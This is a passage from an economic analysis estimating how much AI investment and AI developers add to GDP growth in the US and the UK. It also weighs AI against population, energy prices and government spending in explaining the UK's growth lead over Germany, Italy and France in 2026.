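Rising share prices had about as large an effect. When Furman included them, GDP was 0.6% higher, because households that feel richer spend more. Knightley put the extra spending at 0.44% of GDP, assuming that households spend 1.5 cents of each additional dollar of wealth. A slightly different assumption would change the result a lot. Neither estimate includes any gain in productivity from using AI.

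Some evidence suggests that the AI boom displaced other investment. Furman found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Goldman Sachs economists found that builders' margins on data centres are more than twice as high as on other projects, which draws builders away from other work. But Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that the same economists thought claims about both AI's contribution to growth and its harm to other investment were exaggerated.

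### Equipment in America, services in Britain

Goldman Sachs expects about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including just under $600 billion in the United States, which is roughly 2% of US GDP. In the UK, investment that Allas classed as probably related to AI was less than 0.5% of GDP in 2025, even with ordinary IT spending included. The years and definitions differ, but the US appears to invest at least four times as much in AI relative to the size of its economy.

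The British evidence is mostly about sales by companies that develop and install AI. The US has this kind of activity too. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable part of the US software industry's output. The US has a boom in both equipment and services, while Britain's is mainly in services. New data centres should also add to US services output as they open. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculated that services from these data centres could soon contribute about as much to GDP as the investment has so far.

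AI may for now be adding about as much to growth in the UK as in the US, despite the difference in spending. The Bank of England's estimate for the UK is equivalent to about 0.4 percentage points a year, in the middle of the range of US estimates, which run from zero to 0.8 points after subtracting imports. British suppliers do most of their work in the UK, while much of the US spending goes on imported equipment.

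This comparison is rough because the Bank measured suppliers' output above its trend, while most of the American estimates measure customers' spending and subtract no trend. The Bank's method would count the rapid growth of American AI developers and might give a higher figure for the US.

The two countries look more alike in their use of AI. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects on US productivity so far, and thought the recent improvement mostly reflected changes that began before generative AI spread. The Bank reached a similar conclusion about the UK.

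### The UK's lead over Germany, Italy and France

AI's contribution was too small to explain most of the UK's lead over its neighbours. If computer programming had contributed nothing in the third quarter, UK GDP would still have grown by between 0.5% and 0.6%, faster than in any of those three countries.

UK GDP grew by 1.8% over the first three quarters of 2026, and the industry contributed between 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points of that. The last column below shows how much of the UK's lead over each country this contribution would account for if the same industry had added nothing there.

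| Country | Growth, first three quarters of 2026 (%) | UK lead (points) | Most that computer programming could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.9 | 0.9 | 44–56% |
| Italy | 0.5 | 1.3 | 31–38% |
| France | −0.3 | 2.1 | 19–24% |

These shares overstate AI's role, because they include all of the industry's ordinary business and assume that its foreign counterparts did not grow. France and Germany also have large technology industries. SAP, one of the world's biggest software companies, is German, while the consultancy Capgemini and the AI developer Mistral are French. If computer programming made up 3% of German GDP and grew by a modest 1% a quarter, it would have contributed about 0.1 points to growth, and the industry would explain between a third and just under half of the UK's lead over Germany.

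Population growth also accounts for part of that lead. Germany's population has shrunk slightly while the UK's has grown, and GDP per head rose by 1.2% in both countries over the four quarters to June. The UK moved ahead on this measure only in the latest quarter. Population matters much less in the comparison with France, where GDP per head also grew slowly.

Energy prices are a less convincing explanation. Germany and Italy have larger manufacturing sectors than the UK, so the rise in energy costs probably hurt them more. But France grew least of all, even though it gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, which should have partly protected it. The UK relies heavily on gas and should have been among the more exposed. The US, by contrast, exports oil and gas, so its producers gain when prices rise.

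Government spending has added about as much to UK growth as AI has. UK government consumption rose by 1.6% over the year to the third quarter and makes up just over a fifth of GDP, so it contributed between 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% growth. Fiscal policy may also have affected growth in Germany and France. Germany loosened its constitutional limit on borrowing in 2025 to spend more on defence and infrastructure, while France has been under pressure to reduce its deficit. That fits with Germany growing faster than France in 2026, but it doesn't explain why the UK outgrew both.

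### The limits of comparing seven countries

Japan's GDP fell slightly in the third quarter even though its business investment rose by 1.6%, four times as fast as in the UK. A Japanese official attributed the rise in investment partly to demand for AI-related technology. Household spending dropped by 0.3% after price rises, an earthquake and bad weather, while imports rose by 2.5%.

With only seven countries, a correlation between AI activity and growth would have to be stronger than about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a correlation that strong could reflect something else the fast-growing countries share, and one unusual quarter in one country could reverse it. The revision to US growth for the quarter, from about 0.8% to 1.1%, was larger than the computer programming industry's contribution to UK growth.

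Comparing industries within each country would be a better test. European statistical offices classify industries much as the UK does, so researchers could check whether computer programming grew faster in Britain than in France and Germany. If the rates were similar, AI could explain some of the growth in all three countries but very little of the UK's lead.
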